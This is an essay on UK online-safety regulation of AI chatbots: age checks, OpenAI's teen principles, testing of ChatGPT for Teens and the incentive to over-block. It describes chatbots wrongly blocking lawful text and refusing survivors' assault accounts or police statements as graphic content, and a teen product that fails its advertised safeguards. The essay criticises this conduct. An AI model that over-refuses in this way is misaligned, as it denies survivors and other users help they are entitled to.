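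In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating the age checks on a companion chatbot service run by Novi. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK and nearly 6.5 million worldwide. The investigation shows that companion services can come under the pornography rules, but as written those rules depend on images, video or audio rather than explicit chat.

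So far, the Online Safety Act as a whole shows little sign of having changed what children see. At a hearing in November 2026, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began. Those duties mostly concern social media and search, so the finding doesn't test age checks for chatbots, but it is a good reason not to assume that an age check protects children merely because the law requires one.

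### OpenAI's version for teenagers

Knowing a user's age is useful only if the service uses it sensibly. In December 2025, OpenAI added under-18 principles to its Model Spec, covering users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging them to seek real-world support, treating them neither as small children nor as adults, and being clear about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

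When talking to teenagers, the model should take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play, graphic or explicit content, self-harm and several other subjects. It should offer safer alternatives and encourage them to find trusted support offline. This is sensible when a teenager asks for sexual role-play, but "extra care" is harder to interpret when a girl describes what an adult did to her. She needs the model to keep listening, and she may not have a trusted adult at home.

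OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the higher-risk areas, so an abused girl's safety may also depend on how the model responds when she asks it to keep a secret. If it urges her to tell a parent, it may send her back to her abuser or to someone who protects him.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, which it said had "even stronger built-in protections". Common Sense Media tested it and published the results in October. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the group called the product an "unacceptable risk" because the protections didn't work as marketed. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas.

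Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect a chatbot that alerts them if their child is in trouble, doesn't act like the child's friend, and helps with learning instead of just doing the homework. He said the chatbot behaved much like the previous version in all three respects. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on teen-safety policies for developers earlier that year, so the group is hard to dismiss as simply hostile to the company.

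These three expectations don't directly concern sexual or violent text, so they aren't evidence of how often the product writes it for teenagers. It still matters that the product acts like a friend, because unwanted sexual conversations with companion chatbots often begin as friendly ones. The unreliable alert matters too, although an alert about sexual abuse could reach the abuser.

### Do legal duties encourage over-blocking?

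A service that can be fined for letting illegal text through, but not for blocking lawful text, has a reason to block too much. Under the earlier rule, a company that expects a miss to cost it 1,000 times as much as a wrongful block should block anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being illegal. Many survivors' accounts would exceed that threshold. FIPR adds that nobody has established how well automated tools and upload filters prevent harm, and recommends that Ofcom regulate for outcomes instead of extending the mandate for accredited technologies.

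In response to worries about censorship, Ofcom says it "is not a censor" and doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove (quoted in Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It judges whether a company took appropriate steps, and the company can respond before a final decision. Ofcom also says the law sets a high bar for court orders that block a website, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression.

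This is a fair answer to the charge that officials will choose what people may read, but not to the worry that companies will block lawful text on their own to avoid a fine. One missed threat can lead to an investigation and a news story, while a survivor who closes the chat after a wrongful block usually goes unnoticed.

The 2026 Act offers a partial remedy. It lets ministers extend duties to AI services, including those on complaints procedures and on protecting freedom of expression and privacy. The new regulations could therefore give a survivor a way to challenge a wrongful block, and Ofcom could ask companies to measure such blocks as well as the illegal text they fail to catch. The government hasn't committed to this, and the consultation is a good opportunity to ask for it.

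### Do age checks deter people who need help?

Someone who is frightened or ashamed may well leave if a chatbot asks for her passport before she can write about a rape. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, records wider criticism that the Act threatens privacy and data security. A data breach could also expose more if a service has verified its users, because the service may be able to connect a name with what that person wrote.

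Regulators can reply that their rules don't require age checks for a whole service. Ofcom describes the British duty as preventing children from accessing pornographic content, so a service can check ages only for that content. Australia's rule on explicit chats has a similar aim. A survivor shouldn't need to prove her age to ask about emergency contraception or how to report an assault.

A general chatbot has no separate section for adult material, and the same conversation can move from a novel to a personal account within a few messages. A badly designed system might detect the word "rape" and ask a survivor for identification, which she could easily take as a sign that the system doubts her. Checking age only when someone asks for explicit fiction would avoid this in most cases, provided that the system can distinguish fiction from personal accounts.

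OpenAI's approach avoids requiring identification from everyone, because a user of uncertain age can keep talking in the under-18 version. An adult survivor misclassified as a minor loses little beyond erotica if that version can discuss an assault, explain medical care and help with a detailed police statement. But if it blocks her statement as graphic content, she must either leave out the details or send her identification to a company. Teenagers who have been raped need help with police statements too, so supporting them properly would also reduce the harm to misclassified adults.
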